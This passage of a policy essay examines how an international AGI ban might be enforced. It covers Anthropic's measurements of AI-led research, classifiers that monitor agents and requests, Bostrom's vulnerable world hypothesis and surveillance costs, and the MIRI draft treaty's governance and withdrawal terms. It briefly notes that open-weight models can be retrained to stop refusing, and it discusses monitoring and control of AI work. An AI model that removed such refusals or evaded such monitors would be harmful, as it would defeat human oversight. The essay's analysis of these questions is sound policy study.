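*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposed several ways to track this. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and AI systems did them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the results. The figure therefore depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution,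 and none of the work counted as fully autonomous. But METR's outside assessment also suggests that AI is speeding up development. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of this was due to help from AI.

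Jaffe and Sherburn measured a narrower ability, choosing good experiments. They wrote eight research problems on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist attacks. The AI model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system did the programming. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 matched those scores at about a thirtieth of the cost and with 2.3 times less computation, although the uncertainty in the computation figure is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

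Two facts limit what the speed of that trend shows. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, improved no faster than before, doubling about every 15 months. The problems also gave quick and clear feedback, which much real research does not. Even so, the 2025 judgement no longer holds, because running a model can now contribute substantially to building the next one.

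The small amount of hardware used in the experiment should worry an enforcer even more than the scores. Each attempt had a single H100 for 40 hours, or about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at full speed, which is a seventieth of the largest training run the draft would allow without approval. But the 40 hours did not include the computation needed to run the AI researcher. A rival would need a copy of a capable model and chips to run it on, or access to one on somebody else's servers. An enforcer has the best chance of noticing the work on those servers.

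Counting people becomes much less useful at this point. Scher observes that a secret project now needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research. Anyone with the weights can copy an AI researcher, and no agency can interview all the copies or check where they work. The project would also have fewer employees who might defect. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. The gradual loss of human skills might have helped a long ban, but it would not help if a capable model had kept those skills.

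The enforcer would then have to monitor what people use AI models for. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could scan every request and answer on monitored chips for forbidden research. Companies already do something similar to catch other kinds of misuse. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system flagged around 100,000 records of finished work each week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer. Monitoring on this scale is possible, but AI systems have to do nearly all of it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read what their own agents produced.

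Forbidden research would be harder to recognise than most misuse. An experiment that makes training more efficient looks much like ordinary programming, and a user might disguise its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that developers could instead train their models to refuse to help anyone violate the treaty. This might work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could retrain it to stop refusing.

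Scher says there are fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring humans. This is true of an agent working alone in a laboratory. But most requests to an AI model come from people, and a classifier for forbidden research has to scan innocent conversations too. A regime that began by interviewing 5,000 specialists could therefore end up monitoring what everyone asks a capable AI to do.

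An enforcer would avoid most of this if models capable of AI research did not exist. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and rejecting models that score too well on research tests. In late 2026 the leading companies already have such models, so an enforcer would have to keep their weights from spreading or get the companies to destroy them.

### Is it acceptable to ban research?

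Critics of an indefinite pause object that improvements in AI methods come largely from small experiments and openly shared ideas, and that to stop them everywhere, a government would have to police what people ordinarily regard as free speech. This is a fair description of the draft, because its ban on teaching and publishing would make it illegal to explain some true and useful ideas.

Scher and colleagues do not really dispute this. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and say they are describing what it would take to prevent superintelligence rather than what they would like. They hope to keep the ban narrow enough to do almost no harm outside AI. They also point out that scientists have sometimes restricted themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes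 from different organisms. But those biologists wrote their own rules, and their moratorium the year before had been short, whereas getting a whole field to stop for decades would be much harder.

Their better argument is that without the restrictions, the enforcer would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers or give up the ban. Restricting several thousand specialists would then protect the privacy of billions of other people. Anyone who accepts that the ban is necessary should find this fairly persuasive, but it assumes that restricting the specialists would be enough. If AI models can do the research, the enforcer may have to both restrict the specialists and monitor everyone else.

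## Is this the ubiquitous surveillance of the vulnerable world hypothesis?

An enforcer that monitored everyone's use of AI would be close to the surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asked what would happen if somebody invented an easy way for almost anyone to cause mass destruction. He concluded that civilization could reliably survive such inventions only by watching everyone in the world in real time. Whether a ban on AGI would need the same surveillance depends on what kind of danger AGI is.

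### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Balls can't be put back in the urn, because people can't un-invent a technology.

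Bostrom calls his main example "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing, few would agree without a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the police raid homes for forbidden materials.

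The vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of this worry. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the one the world is in now, and it has three features:

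- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
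- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough |
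| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and it adds up |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the disaster by accident |

"Safe first strike" is a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's nuclear weapons by attacking first, so both would have been afraid to wait. In "worse global warming", the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. "Surprising strangelets" is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom thinks the chance of this is negligible, but he points out that experts sometimes miscalculate. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to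 release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's ingredients would not contribute to the explosion.

### Why both policing and global governance?

Bostrom considers two other ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds both too weak. One is to stop technological development, but stopping all of it would be a catastrophe in itself. He does support giving up particularly dangerous lines of research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers.

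The other option is to change people's motives, so that fewer of them want destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,300 people today. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk from a Type-1 technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many malicious people there would have to be for such a technology to cause devastation. If that number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on, going from 8,300 people to 4,150 lowers the risk by log 2 / log 8,300, or about 8%.

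That leaves policing and governance. Very good policing could stop a malicious individual but not a government that wants to strike first. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own people. For the "safe first strike" scenario, he suggests that a global authority order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspect the states as intrusively as necessary. Alternatively, the authority could keep some nuclear weapons to deter cheats. The MIRI draft resembles the first version, because it would let nobody have an AGI, and a pivotal act resembles the second.

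Some dangers would need both remedies. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, every country would have to watch its own people closely. A country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others, so somebody would need the power to overrule it. In Bostrom's hypothesis, this could be a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world. After a pivotal act, the enforcer would be in much the same position as that superpower.

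Bostrom thinks that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together could deal with most vulnerabilities, including ones nobody has thought of yet. An AGI ban has the much narrower purpose of stopping one technology that people can name in advance. It is closer to giving up laser enrichment than to preparing for every possible black ball, so his argument for watching everybody doesn't automatically apply to such a ban.

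### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see into any cell. He gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse.

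He says if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. Since $140 is 1% of $14,000, this is true only if average GDP per head is above $14,000. In 2019 it was about $11,400 at market exchange rates and about $17,500 at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The table uses rounded figures for population and GDP.

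| Year | People | Cost at $140 each | World GDP at market rates | Share | World GDP at purchasing-power parity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | $88 trillion | 1.2% | $135 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | About $120 trillion | Just under 1% | Over $200 trillion | Under 0.6% |

Market exchange rates are the better guide to the price of cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is the better guide to the wages of local staff. So for a system made mostly of equipment, the claim was slightly wrong when Bostrom published it. It is about right now, partly because inflation has made $140 worth less. But in a country with a GDP of $1,000 per head, $140 per head is 14% of GDP, so richer countries would have to pay most of the bill.

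Bostrom does not try to show that $140 would be enough, and staff alone could use up much of it. With one officer on duty for every 1,000 people, the system would need 8.3 million officers at any moment, or about 35 million in total if they worked 40-hour weeks. At $15,000 a year each, they would cost over $500 billion, nearly half the budget. Each person would still get only 86 seconds of an officer's attention per day. AI would have to do almost all the watching, so the price would depend mainly on the cost of AI monitoring. Bostrom expects that at $140 per person the system would save money overall, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

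Bostrom mentions a far cheaper, partial version in which only people on a list "of heightened concern" wear tags. At this price, tagging the 10 million people assumed earlier to have basic AI skills would cost $1.4 billion a year. The main obstacles to such a system are therefore political and moral, and the politics could change quickly after a disaster. Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear bombs had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters, that would put 830,000 innocent people in prison, and many of them might prefer to wear a tag instead.

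### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also does not say whether ubiquitous surveillance would be good overall, and he says very little about its disadvantages because he considers them well known. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance, which other reasons might outweigh. The strength of that reason, in his view, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

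In practice, Bostrom suggests starting with limited measures in the areas where black balls seem most likely. For biotechnology, these include tracking important materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and improving whistleblower systems. These measures look more like the controls in the MIRI draft than like the Panopticon.

Bostrom's critics often describe him as going further. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, present his paper as a dramatic example of how uncritical thinking about security leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance", and write that he advocates urgent and extensive exceptional measures. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, says they have misunderstood, because the measures Bostrom suggests are proportionate to the threat.

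Ćirković is right that Bostrom does not call for building the Panopticon now, but the misreading is understandable. Bostrom published in a policy journal and began with a list of policy implications. One is that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions, and in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention arrives. He ends by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. A government that already wanted more surveillance could quote these passages and leave out his reservations.

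### Which type of vulnerability is AGI?

In a note, Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability, like his "safe first strike" scenario. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take more risks. This classification seems right if only states and very large companies can build an AGI. In that case, the danger is an arms race between a few known actors, and inspecting their facilities might be enough.

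If individuals could build an AGI, the danger would be closer to "easy nukes", even if building one were not very easy. Bostrom imagines a weapon that a team of five semi-skilled people could produce in a year. Most cities might survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but civilization would probably not last more than a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions. An uncontrolled AGI would be more like the pathogen, because one might be enough to destroy civilization.

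But AGI differs from "easy nukes" in an important way, because its builder may mean well. People might build one to get rich, to cure a disease, or to stop somebody worse from being first. Critics of the hypothesis doubt that many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and those who do may be too isolated or incompetent to succeed. This is a fair point about weapons, even though the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda did try to get nuclear and biological ones, but it is much weaker for AGI.

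People with ordinary motives are easier to deter or persuade than those who want destruction, but there are far more of them. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, 10 million people with basic AI skills would include about ten who want to destroy civilization. Suppose that one in a thousand would build an AGI for ordinary reasons if it were legal and they could. That is 10,000 people. If fear of punishment stopped 99% of them, 100 would still try.

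AGI could also be what Bostrom calls a Type-0 danger, where the main actors would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Monitoring rivals does not address this danger, since the enforcer might be the one making the mistake. After a pivotal act, the enforcer still has an AGI and could wrongly believe that it is under control. Only more caution and better research into the risks would help.

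Builders may also disagree about the danger, and then the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". As in the earlier example of six projects, the chance that at least one group misjudges the danger rises with the number of groups. A ban helps by reducing the number of groups that can act on their own judgement.

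### When would inspectors have to watch people instead of buildings?

Bostrom says that restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some threats, but not if too many parts of the economy need them or if they are already widespread when somebody has the dangerous idea. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a real case that came fairly close. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The bomb needs plutonium, so knowing the design is not enough to build it, as with the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*.

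The scarce ingredient for AGI is chips, so the most important fact is how many the smallest dangerous training run would need. The estimates discussed earlier range from a single gaming card to far more hardware than anyone owns. According to Bostrom, whether the authorities could catch an attempt also depends on how long it takes, how visible it is, and whether they can distinguish it from behaviour they want to allow. For AGI, it also matters whether a dangerous model has already leaked and whether anyone could contain a rival AGI.

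| What decides it | Inspecting facilities may be enough if | Watching people becomes necessary if |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | An AGI takes thousands of specialised chips | A few chips that millions of people own are enough |
| Leaked models | Nobody outside a few secure sites has a dangerous model | Copies have spread and are cheap to run |
| Duration | An attempt takes many months | An attempt takes days |
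| Visibility | The project needs a large building, a lot of power and many staff | One person can do it on an ordinary computer |
| Resemblance to permitted work | Records and sensors reveal forbidden training | It looks like gaming or ordinary programming |
| Effect of one success | Others could contain it, so a few failures are tolerable | One uncontrolled AGI is enough for disaster |

The last row is more about how strict the monitoring must be than about what is monitored. If a single rival AGI would be fatal but takes 10,000 chips to build, the enforcer needs excellent inspections of data centres but has no reason to monitor everyone else. If someone could build one on a laptop but others could contain it, the enforcer could tolerate missing some.

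Monitoring would probably shift gradually from buildings to people. Bostrom expects that a dangerous technology may need special skills and equipment for several years before an average person can use it, and that screening the specialists could reduce the risk in the meantime. The draft's interviews with AI researchers belong to this stage. They would stop being enough once AI systems could supply the skills, as they are already beginning to do.

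Even then, an enforcer would have little use for the freedom tag. To catch somebody making a pathogen at home, the police would need to see what that person did with their hands. A training run happens inside a computer, so once it had started, a camera around the person's neck would show almost nothing for weeks. The enforcer would want monitoring software in every capable chip instead. People could then undress in private, but the software might read their letters, medical records and unfinished work. The altered chips discussed earlier, which could not train an AGI, would avoid this intrusion too.

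Bostrom's point about timing is harder for an enforcer to answer. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning before a Type-1 technology spreads could be as short as hours or days. He therefore suggests that governments might develop the system early and leave most of it unused. With AGI, an enforcer could track the fall in the computing power needed to build it and might have years of warning. But the sudden discovery of a far more efficient method, of the kind Byrnes expects, might give no warning. An enforcer that took this possibility seriously would have a reason to prepare to monitor everyone while data-centre inspections were still working. Such preparations are also dangerous, and whether they are justified depends on how likely the discovery is, which nobody knows.

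### Is the world really vulnerable?

In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the common belief that technology is making small groups more destructive. He had never seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared how deadly various weapons are per dollar. Nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles came out about equal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

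This is good evidence against a gradual increase so far, but a black ball might not arrive gradually. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so somebody who understood the chemistry could start a fire that spread across all the sand. Until then, no record of past accidents would show any danger.

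For AGI, there is also a trend of the kind Hanson asked for, since the training compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling severalfold a year. This shows that capable AI is getting easier to build, but not that it would be destructive. A sceptic can therefore still reject the hypothesis for AGI, but only by arguing that AGI is safe or that others could contain it.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. It is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that more government would cause. He wants people to look for new examples of the second kind as carefully as Bostrom looks for the first, which seems fair, since Bostrom deliberately wrote about only one side. Nielsen's position is between Hanson's and Bostrom's. For most of his life he believed in what he now calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view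 that even in the semi-anarchic condition, technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He has come to doubt it, but he hopes to keep most of the benefits of open science and liberal institutions, for instance by taxing companies for the dangers they create.

Other critics object that the right invention can make a black ball harmless. Cheap vaccines and good masks, for example, might stop an engineered pathogen without surveillance. Bostrom's defenders answer that a technology is not a Type-1 vulnerability if such defences would be enough. That is correct, but it makes the need for surveillance partly a matter of definition and leaves open how many Type-1 vulnerabilities exist.

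Ćirković thinks the urn metaphor is misleading because inventions are not random. A good car mechanic needs to know what the parts of a car do and which are likely to fail, but does not need to monitor every part. Ćirković would like researchers to map possible technologies in a similar way, so that people can identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. Bostrom partly allows for this when he suggests that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour.

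Such a map probably works best for AGI, because researchers identified the danger long before anyone could build one. This is why a ban can begin with chips and laboratories. But the map's most important gap is how efficient an AGI could be, and research to fill that gap might discover the method the enforcer wants nobody to find. Szilard faced the same difficulty in the story of the easy bomb.

### Would surveillance make the world safer?

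Some disasters have no culprit for the police to catch. Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that harmless inventions could together cause a collapse as systems come to depend on one another. The risks add up across parts, just as a ban's yearly risks add up over time. If a system needs 100 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63% chance of failing that year. Companies often don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

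Manheim thinks that global governance and limits on technology could reduce this risk but that preventive policing could not. He regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, and Bostrom claims only that surveillance and governance would handle most vulnerabilities. The argument also matters for the design of a ban, because if every chip in the world ran the same monitoring software, one flaw could disable the inspections everywhere at once. The Spectre security flaw similarly affected all processors that used a common time-saving technique.

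Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so oppressive surveillance could increase the danger and seem to justify still more surveillance. The idea is plausible, but he supports it with fiction and general studies of totalitarianism rather than any count of such people. By the earlier reasoning about halving the residual, doubling it would raise the risk by only about 8%. The effect might be worse for an AGI ban, because resentment could also turn ordinary developers against it, and there are many more of them.

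Another dispute is about whose security the system would serve. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argues that governments should treat threats to human survival as a security matter, with humankind rather than the nation as the thing to protect. He warns that thinking in terms of national security could make such threats worse. For example, a government that sees AGI mainly as a weapon its enemies might get has a reason to build it first.

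Hobson and Corry reply that somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are, and they fear that a global security elite would present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and urgent, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A government that tries to remove every condition that might one day lead to disaster has no obvious point at which to stop. This objection applies to a ban on AGI, which forbids chips and ideas long before anyone has used them to do harm. Fixed limits on cluster size would offer some protection, but the enforcer would have to keep lowering them as methods improved.

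## Would the regime be a world government?

An authority that could keep lowering those limits for the whole world would have some of the powers of a government. Critics of a long ban often say it would need a world government, and supporters of the ban usually deny this. Both could be right, because people use "world government" to mean several different things.

### What counts as a world government?

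In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A world state would have that monopoly over the whole Earth. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, uses a fuller definition by the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt. Wendt's world state has a monopoly of force that all nations accept as legitimate, makes and enforces law over them, and can act as a single agent. Craig considers the monopoly on weapons of war indispensable, because a world government without it could not make a nuclear power obey. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Wendt thinks a world government is inevitable.

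Philosophers often use a looser definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as "all humankind united under one common political authority", without specifying how the authority gets people to comply. Immanuel Kant, who wanted lasting peace, argued in 1795 against merging all states into one. He thought laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states.

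In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the wider term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could defeat would all be singletons. Even a moral code could be one, if nearly everybody enforced it and it was detailed enough to coordinate the world's behaviour. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

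The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that a world government need not be a state. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he expects that if countries escape anarchy, they will do so by accepting increasingly authoritative restraints on one another while reducing their nuclear forces. A global agency might, for example, hold part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons and release them only under agreed conditions. No one would command everyone else, and in *Bounding Power* Deudney calls this avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy. The United States before the Civil War was somewhat like this. The union had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but its members had too little independence to count as separate countries.

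These definitions suggest six tests. The first is universal reach, from the encyclopedia's definition. Weber and Wendt add three more: supremacy over states, coercive power and, since a state's laws apply to people as well as to governments, direct power over individuals. The fifth is whether the authority can define its own remit, which would make it more like a government than one that carries out instructions. The sixth is whether members can leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", because there would be no other country to move to. A state's equivalent of moving away is withdrawing from a treaty.

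The table applies the tests to four possible enforcers.

| Test | The only owner of an AGI, after a pivotal act | One dominant state without an AGI | The MIRI draft | An inspection treaty like the IAEA's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach everyone? | Yes | Not nuclear-armed rivals | Yes, including countries that never joined | Only states that accept inspections |
| Does it overrule states? | Yes | Weaker ones | On AI, all except the United States and China | No |
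| Can it use force? | Yes | Yes | Its members can | No, it can only report a violation |
| Does it have direct power over individuals? | As much as it wants | Some, through sanctions | A little, since national agencies do the punishing | Almost none |
| Can it change its own remit? | Yes | Yes | Its two-member council can | Not without the states concerned |
| Can a state leave? | No | It never joined | Only by giving up its AI chips | Yes |

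An ordinary inspection treaty meets almost none of the criteria for a world government. For example, when the IAEA sought the power to look for undeclared nuclear activities, each country had to agree separately, and some still have not.

If a pivotal act worked as intended, the owner of the only AGI would be a singleton. Deudney thought nuclear weapons had blocked the usual way states form, where one group becomes strong enough to subdue the others. Countries can now destroy each other much more easily than they can conquer each other, and he did not expect any group on Earth to regain the necessary advantage. An AGI that could destroy every rival's chips against the will of nuclear-armed governments would give its owner that advantage. The owner would still not be a state in Weber's sense unless people accepted its power as legitimate, and most governments would probably regard it as an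 enemy.

The regime might also choose to do very little with this power. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that guarantees security but is almost undetectable in daily life. Yudkowsky's chip-melting machines would be an extreme case if they only stopped people from networking GPUs. If nobody could ever reprogram them, they would be more like a new law of nature than a government. But in his version somebody can choose to unlock AGI development, and whoever did so would be deciding for the whole world.

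A dominant state without an AGI has more obvious limits. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. No country has bombed North Korea's since it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state that tried to impose an AGI ban alone could probably coerce most countries, but not a nuclear power that makes its own chips, such as China.

### Two governments and everybody else

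The MIRI draft is the hardest to classify because it treats the United States and China so differently from other countries. MIRI says these two may remain the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the treaty's technical body. Either country can veto the technical body's actions. Other countries may take part in the council's debates if the council invites them.

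The arrangement would affect ordinary research in every member country. Under Scher and colleagues' Article IV, any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A university in Brazil would need approval from both for a run that 16 H100s could finish in about a week, and either inspector could refuse or demand changes.

The council can also rewrite the rules. The technical body may change definitions, limits and inspection methods as long as neither council member vetoes the change. More fundamental changes require an amendment, which takes effect once both council members agree. Other countries may suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. So two governments that rule about a fifth of the world's population could impose obligations that the other members never accepted.

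A member that objects may withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it must either send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to council-approved places abroad or let inspectors verify that they are permanently disabled. These terms are a response to North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues found no precedent for terms so strict. They formally apply to the United States and China too, but it is hard to imagine either country shipping out its chips under the other's supervision.

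Leaving would not end the obligation either, because Article XII allows members to take "protective actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence or is about to. These include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips, and military attacks on data centres. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not use the article as a pretext to take territory or change a government, and they must state publicly what they are attacking and when they will stop. Other members agree not to retaliate against a proper protective action or treat it as aggression.

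The treaty requires no vote before an attack. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary or disproportionate. But since the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would use force against such a serious threat whatever a treaty said, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and discourage abuse. That is plausible, though the rules would restrain the two strongest members least.

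*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares power much more widely. Every member has a vote in an annual conference. The council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries that the conference elects. A majority of the council can order an inspection, so China could not veto one on its own territory. Any member can block an amendment, although a majority of the council can change the limits on training and chips.

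This fairer version is more like a world government in one respect, because a majority could overrule a superpower. Scher and colleagues chose a small council partly because it could adapt quickly and partly because the agreement cannot work without both leading AI powers. Their draft is a treaty that neither of those powers can change without the other, but for every other country it is close to a government with authority over a single subject.

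### What happened when the United States proposed this for atomic energy?

The nearest historical precedent is from 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That January, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how the world could control nuclear technology. The State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, to prepare an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who did most of the work, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

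The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March, concluded that international inspection alone would not be adequate if countries ran their own atomic industries. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. Countries with such plants would also remain rivals, each wanting to be ready in case the agreement broke down. And the consultants doubted that police work alone would attract scientists good enough to keep up with the people they were watching.

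The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Inspectors would have a much easier job, because any dangerous plant that belonged to a country would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its own plants around the world. If a government seized the ones on its territory, everybody would know, and other countries would have plants on their territory too.

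The MIRI draft uses part of this idea. An undeclared cluster above 16 H100s is a violation even if it is used only to forecast the weather. But owners keep their declared data centres, so inspectors still have to work out what the chips are doing, which the consultants wanted to avoid. An exact equivalent of their plan would be an international agency that owned every large cluster and rented out computing time. Inspection would be simpler, but the agency would control a much larger part of the economy.

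President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Within a week the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. Its proposal also kept the veto. In December the UN commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

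Craig thinks that Stalin would never have agreed, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to mainly Western inspectors and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Washington was also unwilling to take risks, because the discovery of Soviet spies had made cheating seem likely, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a 99% guarantee against it too weak. In Craig's account, Baruch's version let the United States blame Moscow for a failure that both sides had chosen. He concludes that neither side would have disarmed permanently without an authoritative world government, or accepted one that the other dominated.

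This is only one case, and Stalin had many reasons to refuse. Still, a pivotal act would raise the same dispute about who disarms first. The enforcer would keep its AGI while everybody else opened their laboratories, and a suspicious government would have even less reason to trust it than Stalin had to trust Truman. The MIRI draft avoids the dispute about who goes first by making both leading powers stop at the same time. It also avoids the dispute over the veto, but it does so by letting each member decide for itself when to attack.

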